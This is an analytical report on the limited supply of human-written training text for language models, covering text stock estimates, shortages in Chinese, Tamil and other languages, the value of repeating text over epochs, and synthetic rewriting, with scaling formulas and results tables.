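The early end of the interval, 2026, now looks unlikely. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7×10^28 FLOP, more than fifty times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, would reduce that to about eleven times. A company could have done a much larger run without disclosing it, but an elevenfold increase in about a year would be well above the recent trend.

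Soofi S also shows that a developer doesn't need frontier computing power to use a lot of text. The model uses only 3.2 billion parameters for each token, so it was trained on about 8,300 tokens per active parameter. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 5×10^23 FLOP, half the lower limit for a mid-tier model. Yet the consortium used nearly twice as much text as Meta did for Llama 3. Droste and colleagues report that others could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture from publicly obtainable sources. The main exception is a newspaper archive under a commercial licence. A builder of this size working mainly in English had far more text available than a compute-optimal run would have needed.

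The 2024 estimate of the stock of usable text seems to be the latest full one, and recent warnings mostly repeat it. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites Epoch AI for the claim that high-quality public text could run out within six years, which matches the 2032 end of the 2024 estimate's interval. The projections in Stanford's 2026 AI Index also match that interval exactly, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

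A new estimate would have to account for changes to the web since 2024. More websites now block the crawlers that collect training text. There is also more machine-written text, which Villalobos and colleagues left out of their model of how the web grows. DeepSeek filters out pages that programs have generated in bulk, to avoid model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow from training on model output. If much of the new text on the web is machine-written, the supply of human writing could grow more slowly than the number of pages.

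### Languages with less text

These totals combine all languages, but the web is divided very unevenly among them. Stan cites figures from W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, showing that about 49% of websites are in English, 6% in Spanish, 5% in Japanese and 1.3% in Chinese. Table.Media's *AI* (2024) puts Common Crawl at 43.2% English and 5.2% Chinese. The two sources agree fairly well on English but differ by a factor of four on Chinese, perhaps partly because W3Techs counts websites regardless of size, while Common Crawl's shares describe the contents of an archive.

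Applied to the indexed web, with 20% of the text usable, these shares give somewhere between 1.3 and 5 trillion distinct tokens of good Chinese text and about 45 trillion of English. (This assumes that pages in every language are equally long and equally good, so the figures are very rough.)

The share of web content that is in English is disputed. Villalobos and colleagues cite an observatory of linguistic diversity that puts it at only 20%. If that share and their own figure for the amount of English text are both right, the whole web is 2.25 times as large as they estimated. They consider this difference too small to change their conclusions about the total. But all the additional text would be in other languages, which would have more than three times as much text as the original estimate implies.

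Small languages have far less usable text than Chinese by any measure. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes several years of work on a text collection centred on Norwegian. The first version had 25 billion tokens, including some Danish, Swedish, German and English. The team reached 51 billion in 2024 by adding newspaper articles, and 88 billion in early 2025 by adding an updated collection from the national library and transcripts from the public broadcaster NRK. Those 88 billion tokens are less than a three-hundredth of the text used for DeepSeek-V4.

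*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model with 2.5 billion parameters, for which the team gathered 39 billion distinct tokens. It reports that collecting the text took more of the project's time than training the model. The team had to convert scanned and badly encoded books into usable text and remove duplicates across collections. They repeated some of the text to train on 50 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The 6ND rule puts the training compute at 7.5×10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a mid-tier run. At that scale, computing power is cheap and text is the main limit. A mid-tier model at 20 tokens per parameter would need at least 1.8 trillion tokens, 46 times as much Tamil text as the team had.

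Much more text is available in German, but Droste and colleagues still found good German text scarce. They trained on the best tenth of a large German web collection 8.4 times, more repetition than Villalobos and colleagues thought sensible for the stock as a whole. They also licensed 193 million articles from German newspapers and trade magazines, and added machine translations and synthetic German text. Based on the published shares, German made up about 2.5 trillion of the model's 27 trillion training tokens.

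### How much a model can borrow from English

Most developers building models for smaller languages also train on other languages, relying on a model's ability to learn a skill in one language and use it in another. The pretraining data for the Korean model A.X K2 was 73% English in the first stage and 90% in the last. Only about 9% of Soofi S's training data was German, yet it had the best German results of the fully open models in its developers' comparison, 5.9 points ahead of the much larger Apertus 70B. Some of its widest leads were on programming and mathematics problems posed in German, although most of its training data on those subjects was in English or in programming languages.

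These results suggest that general skills transfer well, but they don't measure how much of the German performance came from English. The training mixture also included reasoning examples in German, many of them machine translations. Droste and colleagues used reworded training questions from 25 standard tests, in both languages, and disclosed a contamination problem in four of those question sets. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without the English text.

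Translation is another way to borrow from English, and the results vary. Droste and colleagues used machine-translated German on a large scale. But general instruction data translated into Tamil had made the Tamil team's first model worse, so for Agaram they used only about 1.5 billion of the 8.8 billion translated tokens available. They had even less choice with Tamil in Latin letters, which many people use in chat messages, because people had written only about 20 million of the roughly 1.35 billion training tokens. Machine translation is probably better into German than into Tamil, so it probably helps least in the languages that have the least text.

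Local knowledge transfers between languages less easily than mathematical skill. DeepSeek says it built a larger multilingual collection for V4 to capture little-known facts from different cultures. Such facts may appear only in the local language, in which case neither English text nor translations of it would supply them. A developer with little text in a language can probably build a model that reasons well in it, but the model may know little about the place where people speak it.

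### China's shortage and its 2028 dataset plan

Stan reports that Chinese experts increasingly expect a shortage of good Chinese-language text to hold back the country's AI developers as much as the shortage of advanced chips does. Stan attributes the text shortage to how little of the web is in Chinese and to two very large platforms, WeChat and Douyin, that don't share their data with outside developers. Better hardware cannot solve this problem, according to the article.

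That probably overstates how much the shortage limits capability. Chinese developers can also train on English text and code. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, several times the rough estimate above for distinct, good Chinese text on the indexed web. If a lack of Chinese text held developers back as much as a lack of chips, a Chinese company would struggle to get as close to the frontier as Lambert thinks Moonshot has with Kimi K3. The shortage may still affect how well models write Chinese and how much they know about China.

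In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a draft plan to build validated datasets by the end of 2028. The plan is mainly about data from industry, though Stan presents it as Beijing's response to the shortage. The draft, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), describes a shift from chatbots towards systems that make decisions and act in the physical world. It calls for "a number of" datasets in key fields and sets no target for Chinese prose. The Beijing municipal government's list of wanted data, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes first-person videos of hands handling objects, 3D design files and sensor readings from robot grippers.

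China's official dataset totals can't be used to estimate how much new Chinese text there is, because nearly all of the volume must be video, images, measurements and the like. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,565 petabytes by the end of June, over 60% more than three months earlier. That is about 900 times larger than all the plain text on the indexed web, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at about 1.75 petabytes (250 billion pages of 7,000 bytes each). Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data, which may help with specialised tasks even if it adds little to pretraining.

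It is less clear who will be able to use the datasets. Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026) describes a new national platform that will bring together data held in many places, and connects the wider programme to the government's aims of social control and national security. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) reports that the plan also encourages companies to sell datasets and aims to build agreement that users should pay for good data. More data may exist by 2028, but a small Chinese developer may have to buy much of it.

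## Training longer on the same text

A developer that runs short of text can train for several epochs, or full passes, on the text it has. The forecast of a shortage in 2028 assumes that doing so can get up to five times as much value from the text as a single pass. Since 2023, researchers have measured how fast the value of repetition fades and have found ways to slow the decline. Nearly all of their experiments used models and datasets thousands of times smaller than those of a frontier run, so it is uncertain how well the results apply at that scale.

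### Why repetition stops helping

During the first pass through its training text, every passage is new to the model. An adjustment that improves its predictions will usually help with other text too, because it reflects something general about grammar, facts or style. On later passes, the model has already learned much of this, and it can also improve its predictions by memorising the text, which doesn't help it predict text it has never seen.

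To detect memorisation, researchers hold some text out of training and measure the model's loss on it as training proceeds. At first the loss falls on both the training text and the held-out text. After too many epochs, it keeps falling on the training text but rises on the held-out text, which means the model is overfitting. Large models reach this point sooner because they have more capacity to memorise. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens. The held-out loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, and after fewer than four for one with 2 billion.

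### The four-epoch rule

Most research on the subject starts from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. In one set of runs they fixed the model size and the computing budget and varied only how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Results on 19 language tasks were also about the same up to four epochs, or passes through the text. The common rule that four epochs are nearly as good as new text comes from these results.

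(They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the text without hurting performance on ordinary language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then repeating it four times would give eight times as many useful training tokens.)

To describe the declining value of later epochs, they replaced the number of tokens in the loss formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

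U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Training for four epochs (R = 3) is then equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 epochs are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. The equivalent cannot exceed 16 times as much, however often the text is repeated. The fivefold allowance in the 2028 forecast corresponds to between five and six epochs.

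In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was wrong for heavy repetition. Some of their models, including those that ran for 44 epochs, got worse partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss.

### Stronger regularisation and model averaging

Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited computing power and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The compute-optimal model for that much text would have about 10 million parameters.

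With the usual training recipe, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The paper points out that this contradicts the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, in which loss never rises with more epochs, and that Muennighoff's team left out most of its overfitted runs when fitting it.

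Their main remedy was a much stronger form of an old technique, weight decay. At every adjustment, the training program also shrinks all the parameters slightly, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it in the same direction. This is a kind of regularisation, the general term for changes to training that discourage memorisation. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. For their largest models, Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 3.2, about 30 times the norm. With this change, and with the other settings tuned again, larger models were steadily better. Their losses closely followed the curve

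loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the loss approaches 3.43 without ever reaching it. That limit is the loss asymptote. At 300 million parameters the curve is still 0.17 above it, and at 1.4 billion only 0.04. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their asymptotes, which estimate the best result each recipe could give with unlimited computing power.

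They then trained several copies of a model, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged the copies' scores for each possible next token. This lowered the loss further, possibly because each copy learns somewhat different features of the text. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters gave a lower loss than the limit a single model approaches as its size increases. Letting each copy overfit a little, by using twice as many epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model, also improved the average.

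| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual recipe, best settings | 3.75 | Trained |
| One model of 300 million parameters, strong weight decay | 3.57 | Trained |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | Asymptote |
| Eight averaged models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | Trained |
| Unlimited number of averaged models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | Asymptote |
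| Unlimited number and size | 3.17 | Asymptote |

The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. That figure relies on extrapolating both the number of models and their size. The best combination that was actually trained, five averaged models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the usual recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

Running an averaged group takes as much compute as running all its members separately, which would make it impractical for most products. Kim and colleagues therefore used distillation. They had the group of eight generate text, then trained a new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the gain from averaging while using an eighth of the compute to run.

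They also tested repetition and averaging on a realistic task, further training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. Eight averaged copies that trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average across three mathematics tests, while a single model that trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in text. Part of the advantage came from using smaller batches, which means the model processed less text before each adjustment. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches, so repetition and averaging alone probably saved less text.

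Saving text this way takes an enormous amount of computation. If each of the five larger models trained for 16 epochs, as the researchers' doubling rule implies, the five together used about 1.3×10^20 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much computation would be enough to train a model on 21 billion tokens, a hundred times the text the researchers had. The benefit was equivalent to having less than four times as much text.

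Others report larger savings. The company behind qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest with fixed text and unlimited computing, claims a tenfold saving at 100 million tokens by averaging models that total 18 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have reviewed that claim independently. Another approach uses less computation by passing the text through the same layers of the network several times instead of adding parameters. In small experiments with repeated text, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that this matched the best larger models with 2.2 times less computation.

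### Scaling laws that include overfitting

Several teams have since replaced the 2023 formula with ones that allow the loss to rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters on up to 6 billion distinct tokens. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count fully as training text but also add a penalty:

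L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D now includes repeated tokens, and P measures how easily a given training recipe overfits. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per distinct token. In the full version, each additional epoch does more harm than the last. Unlike the 2023 formula, this version implies that once the computing budget is large enough, a developer should train a larger model for fewer epochs.

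Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice with 500 million tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP of compute. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Their model had lower prediction error, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3 for the other. They attribute the difference in recommendations to the 2023 formula's baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken it from DeepMind's experiments, and it fitted their own single-epoch runs poorly.

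The new law also helps explain the result on weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but made models worse when they saw the text only once. Strong weight decay therefore helps only developers with enough computing power to repeat their text many times.

Chai and Xiong estimated how much new text would give the same benefit as each repeated token. Most of their models had 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs at ordinary ratios of text to parameters, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. When distinct text grew along with the model, the best number of epochs stayed at about four. Code lost value faster than prose when repeated, and repeating each portion of text many times in a row was far worse than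 spacing the repeats out. They used no weight decay, which probably makes repetition look more harmful than it has to be.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) directly conflicts with Chai and Xiong's finding that repetition becomes more valuable as the amount of text per parameter increases. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and concluded that repetition is worth less as models grow and as text per parameter increases. They extrapolated that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should repeat text less. Chai and Xiong suspect that the difference comes from the method, because Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated text from a fitted formula, where small errors in the loss turn into large errors in that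 value.

### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model learns instead by filling in gaps. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain. To write, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps. When a passage is repeated during training, it has different gaps each time, so the model has less opportunity to memorise it.

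In July 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University claimed that this gives diffusion models an advantage when text is scarce. Their paper, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, reports that ordinary models are better at first but soon overfit on repeated text, while diffusion models keep improving and overtake them. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits a scaling law to more than 21,000 training runs and extrapolates that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before getting worse. This would take 6.6×10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about three times the estimate for GPT-4. The paper also finds that when text is used only once, diffusion models need two to five times as much of it as ordinary models with the same computing budget.

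Later experiments suggest that the advantage came mostly from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the benefit mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable regularisation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper limit on its loss, so the ordinary model isn't necessarily better.)

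When Xu and colleagues also trained well-regularised ordinary models on passages with some tokens randomly hidden, the models improved about as much as they would have with 1.3 times as much text. Developers can get this benefit without switching to diffusion.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. As the amount of text increased, the losses for all three recipes fell at nearly the same rate, which implies that the fivefold saving would persist with larger datasets. But a frontier run with 15 trillion tokens would use over 9,000 times as much text as their largest test.

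The formulas give very different answers at that scale. The table shows their estimates for a model of 2 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal size for a run like Grok 4, trained twice on 15 trillion distinct tokens. Each estimate is how much the second pass would help, as a share of how much the same amount of new text would help.

| Basis for the estimate | Value of the second reading |
| --- | --- |
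| Muennighoff and colleagues | 97% |
| Chai and Xiong, if strong weight decay cuts the penalty by 70% | 81% |
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 45% |
| Qin and colleagues | 21% |

The two middle estimates combine the measured penalty with DeepMind's loss formula, and all four extend results from much smaller models. The estimates show why success in small experiments is weak evidence for larger models. In a small model, new text lowers the loss a lot, so a modest penalty for repetition cancels little of the gain. At 15 trillion tokens, doubling the text lowers the loss by only about a tenth as much as in the small models, so a penalty of the same size cancels much more of the gain.

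Developers already repeat text at this scale, as the Soofi S team did with its best data. That model's good results suggest that a few epochs do no serious harm, though they don't show how much better new text would have been. Two or three epochs therefore seem reasonable for a frontier developer, but there is little basis for counting on a fivefold saving beyond that.

Training time is another obstacle. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches delay overfitting. On a billion tokens, a model of 1.5 billion parameters stopped improving after 8 epochs with a common batch size, but after 20 with a batch one-eighth as large. Combining the documents differently each epoch, along with other changes, extended this to 32. But smaller batches require more adjustments to the model, which must be made one after another, with less work to divide among chips at each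 step. Min estimates that a model of 70 billion parameters with 10 trillion distinct tokens could need over 20 years of training to get nearly all the benefit.

### Who gains from repetition

These methods save text by using more computation, so at the frontier they mainly help companies that have too little text for their computing power. A company with 5×10^26 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens could train a model of 2 trillion parameters for 2.7 epochs, instead of training an oversized model on a single pass. By the 2023 formula, this would be worth as much as 39 trillion tokens of new text, close to the 41 trillion the company would ideally have. By the formula from Qin and colleagues, it would be worth only 18 trillion. A follower with a tenth of the computing power already has enough text and gains almost nothing from these methods, so repetition restores some of the lead that the larger company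 would lose in a text shortage.

Even the leading companies lack the computing power for the most extreme method. Training on 15 trillion tokens in the same proportions as the five averaged models would take about 1,500 times the computing power that xAI used for Grok 4. If a fivefold saving in text did carry over to that scale with little extra computing power, it would delay the shortage by only about two years at the growth rate in the 2028 forecast.

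Builders working in small languages can gain more, because repeating a small dataset takes little compute. After filtering, one public web collection has roughly 100 million tokens left in Basque or Slovenian. Muennighoff and colleagues got the best results from a dataset of that size by using about 7,000 times the compute-optimal budget, which is still only about 3×10^19 FLOP. The team behind the Tamil model Agaram could train a model of 7.8 billion parameters on four passes through its 39 billion distinct tokens for about 7×10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a mid-tier run. But training five averaged models in the proportions that Kim and colleagues used would take about 5×10^24 FLOP, as much as a mid-tier model.

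A mid-tier developer working in English has little reason to repeat text, since it can already get more than it needs. If it does repeat its best text, having fewer chips may not be much of a disadvantage. Min found that, with the same deadline, training with small batches on fewer chips could produce a better model than training with large batches on more.

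## Using models to write training text

A developer with a limited supply of human writing can repeat it during training, or use another model to rephrase it or write new text. In experiments, such synthetic text often improves the trained model more than repetition does, but it works best when the training mixture still includes a good deal of human text.

### Rewriting, new writing and added reasoning

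Most recent research is about rewriting. A developer gives a model, called the rewriter, a human-written web page and asks it to, for example, restate the page in the style of an encyclopedia or turn it into questions and answers. The rewritten text has new wording, but all its facts should come from the page.

A developer can also have a model write documents from scratch. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues picked keywords at random from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters about them. The facts in such chapters come from whatever the model learned in its own training. Microsoft used a lot of textbook-style text to train its Phi models. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argue that such text particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledge that it gives a model a weaker grounding in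 facts and may lead the model to make more things up.

The third method keeps the human document and adds an explanation to it. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model reads each document and writes out how an expert might think it through, and the developer places this reasoning after the original text. In one example, the answer on a maths page, 890, depends on several steps that the page leaves out. Without those steps, a small model can do little except memorise the number.

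Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one of them on documents with added reasoning. That model scored 50% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 19% for the other, although it saw only about a third as many documents. It averaged 43.9 over five tests, close to the 46.8 of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on 150 times as many tokens. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, so some of the improvement probably came from what DeepSeek-R1 had already learned. Llama also scored 11 points higher on MMLU, which depends more on knowing facts.

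### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety as each generation trains on the output of the last. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 new documents in which it mentions the fact at the same rate. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. If the process repeats, the chance that the fact has disappeared reaches 73% after five generations. Each model also makes small errors in imitating its training text, and these build up over generations.

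In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process for several generations. The models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, and by the ninth generation one of them continued a passage about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each generation, the decline was much smaller.

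Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their human text. In their experiments, models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. They also worked out why for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If the data is replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If it accumulates, generation n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, because its data is a shrinking share of the total. These additions never sum to more than π²/6 times the first, so the error stays below 1.65 times its starting value.

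The proof covers only linear regression, and the experiments used small language models. Accumulation also requires developers to identify human-written text, which is becoming harder on the open web. Still, severe collapse seems to result from a procedure that no serious developer follows.

A single round of synthetic text can still do some harm. Kang and colleagues found no sign of model collapse when they trained models on rewritten pages, but when they mixed in a lot of text from textbooks made up by a model, they found patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

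### Mixing rewritten and human text

Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web pages and model-written text in different proportions. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained only on web pages. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the training sets were large. A one-third share of textbook chapters also helped eventually, but a two-thirds share was worse than none. The web pages came from Common Crawl without any quality filter, so ordinary filtering might provide part of the same speedup.

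Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face used a stronger comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores over 12 tests. Training on DCLM, a well-filtered public collection of web pages, gave a score of 13.8. A mixture of half human text and half pages rewritten as maths problems gave 15.3, and a mixture with pages rewritten as tables gave 14.8. Pages paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.1, so changing a text's structure seems to help more than changing its wording.

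Some of that gain may come from making the training text look like the tests. Training on tables greatly improved results on a question-and-answer reading test but lowered them on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues warn against treating gains like the one on the reading test as evidence of better data in general. Adding human text restored some of the lost everyday knowledge, and all four of their new formats worked better in a mixture than alone.

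The rewriter doesn't have to be large. In their experiments, text from a rewriter with 1 billion parameters was as useful as text from one with 27 billion, even for training a model with 6.2 billion. The variety of the text mattered more than the rewriter's size. They asked two rewriters of the same size for maths problems with solutions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 always supplied a complete solution, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 did so only 68% of the time. Yet the models trained on SmolLM2's text were better. Qwen 3's texts were repetitive, with 7,619 in a sample of 10,000 beginning in exactly the same way.

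Rewriting could also enlarge the stock of usable text. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. If a small model can salvage much of the web text that Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to discard, their estimate of the stock is too low. Nobody has tested this on anything close to a frontier model.

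### How much of the text to rewrite

Rewriting uses computing power that could otherwise go into training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, therefore looked for the share of rewritten text that gives the best model once the cost of writing it is included. They extended the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues:

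L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. E was a constant in the original formula, but here it depends on R. Adding rewrites supplies material that the human text lacks, but removing human text loses some of its material, so E(R) is lowest at some share between no rewrites and all rewrites. F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, and is zero when there is enough text to avoid repetition. The formula assumes that rewrites change the loss a model eventually approaches, but not how quickly it gets there.

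Roberts and colleagues began with the case where human text is plentiful. Their human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They excluded pages collected in 2023 or later to limit the amount of machine-written text. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had rewritten the pages as maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They trained about 600 models at 11 different shares of rewritten text.

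The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3×10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. A larger computing budget allows a larger model, which needs more compute to train on each token. Rewriting a token takes the same compute as before, so it takes less relative to training on one. The estimated best share levels off at about 33%, which is what it would be if rewriting took no compute.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to small runs and used it to plan one 33 times as large. The loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. They trained four models at this scale, each with 21.9 billion parameters, on 76 billion tokens each. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte (lower is better) on Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources, and its share of correct answers on three question-answering tests.

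| Share of rewritten text | Average loss | Loss on code | Loss on Wikipedia | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.061 | 1.106 | 0.726 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.694 | 0.716 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.680 | 0.723 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 59.4% |
| The rewriter, SmolLM2 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.758 | 60.6% |

The model trained on 32% rewritten text had a lower loss than its rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't set a firm limit on models trained with its text. But the model trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six sources. The comparison also used SmolLM2 after Hugging Face had turned it into an assistant, which made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Against the earlier version, the model trained with rewrites was ahead on only three sources. That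 model is also 13 times larger than SmolLM2, so it costs more to run.

Code accounts for about a third of the improvement in average loss. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of it, and its rewrites contained some of what it had learned. For tests of maths and programming, the estimated best share of rewritten text was 100%. On most kinds of ordinary web and encyclopedia text, rewriting reduced the loss by less than 2%, and it hardly changed the share of correct answers.

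The benefit was also much smaller when the human text was better. In small runs that used DCLM instead of FineWeb-Edu, the best share was about 8% and the estimated gain was one-fourteenth as large, so 32% is a poor guide for a developer with a carefully filtered collection. The large runs also used only about 3.5 tokens per parameter, far fewer than is usual now.

### When human text is scarce

A frontier developer short of text can't count on having a stronger model to supply knowledge missing from its own data. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation by limiting themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model size, they pretrained a rewriter of the same size on those tokens. They then used 4,000 example rewrites from a stronger model, GLM-5.2, to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. These examples totaled only 7 million tokens. The rewriter repeatedly produced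 new versions of the same documents, and they trained the final model on a mixture of these and the originals.

At all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone. The best share of rewrites again rose with the amount of compute. For the largest model, it was 13% with enough compute for 3 epochs on the human text and 71% with enough for 24. When that model trained for 24 epochs without rewrites, it overfitted badly and ended with a loss of 1.51. Stopping at the best point would have given 1.24, while the best mixture reached about 1.16.

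The rewriter had learned almost everything it knew from the same 5 billion tokens, so it could add very little knowledge. Rewriting probably helped because a document is harder for a model to memorise when its wording keeps changing, much as hiding random tokens helped in the experiments on diffusion models. Roberts and colleagues didn't compare rewriting with groups of averaged models, which also make better use of scarce text, so it is unclear which is better or whether their gains add up.

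On question answering, however, repeating text worked as well as rewriting it, or better, for the 3-billion-parameter model until the budget exceeded 6 epochs, and for the smallest model at nearly every budget. The budgets leave out the compute used to pretrain the rewriter, which equals one epoch, or 4% of the largest budget and a third of the smallest.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained the rewriter to write more useful text. Their method rewards the rewriter for text that is well written, faithful to the source and informative for the model being trained, in its current state. Whenever that model stops improving, they update the rewriter and have it rewrite the documents again. They gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. With this method, the human text was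 worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as with plain repetition.

At the two larger sizes, Yu and Xiong got better results from rewritten text than from an equivalent amount of distinct human text, though they say the comparison isn't like for like. Their rewriter started from a published model that had trained on far more text than they allowed the new models, and some of its knowledge may have reached the new models despite the reward for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had a similar advantage when they restricted a model to 10 billion tokens of human text. Added reasoning kept improving the model after repetition had stopped helping, but a much better-trained model had written that reasoning.

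Roberts and colleagues' result is the best evidence for a frontier company, because it depends least on outside knowledge. Their 3-billion-parameter model had fewer than two human tokens per parameter, a shortage at least as severe as a company would face with 5×10^26 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens. But that company would have 3,000 times as much text as they used, and earlier work doesn't settle whether the gains last at larger sizes. Qin and colleagues, who were pessimistic about repetition, projected that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than about 7 billion parameters. The 21.9-billion-parameter run is evidence against this, but it had plenty of human text and a rewriter with outside knowledge.

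### What rewriting costs

For every rewritten token, the rewriter has to read about one token of the original and write one new token, each at the usual cost of about two operations per parameter. If N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, the total cost is

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

Dividing the second part by the first gives the extra cost as a share of the training cost:

extra cost = ⅔ × R × N_r/N

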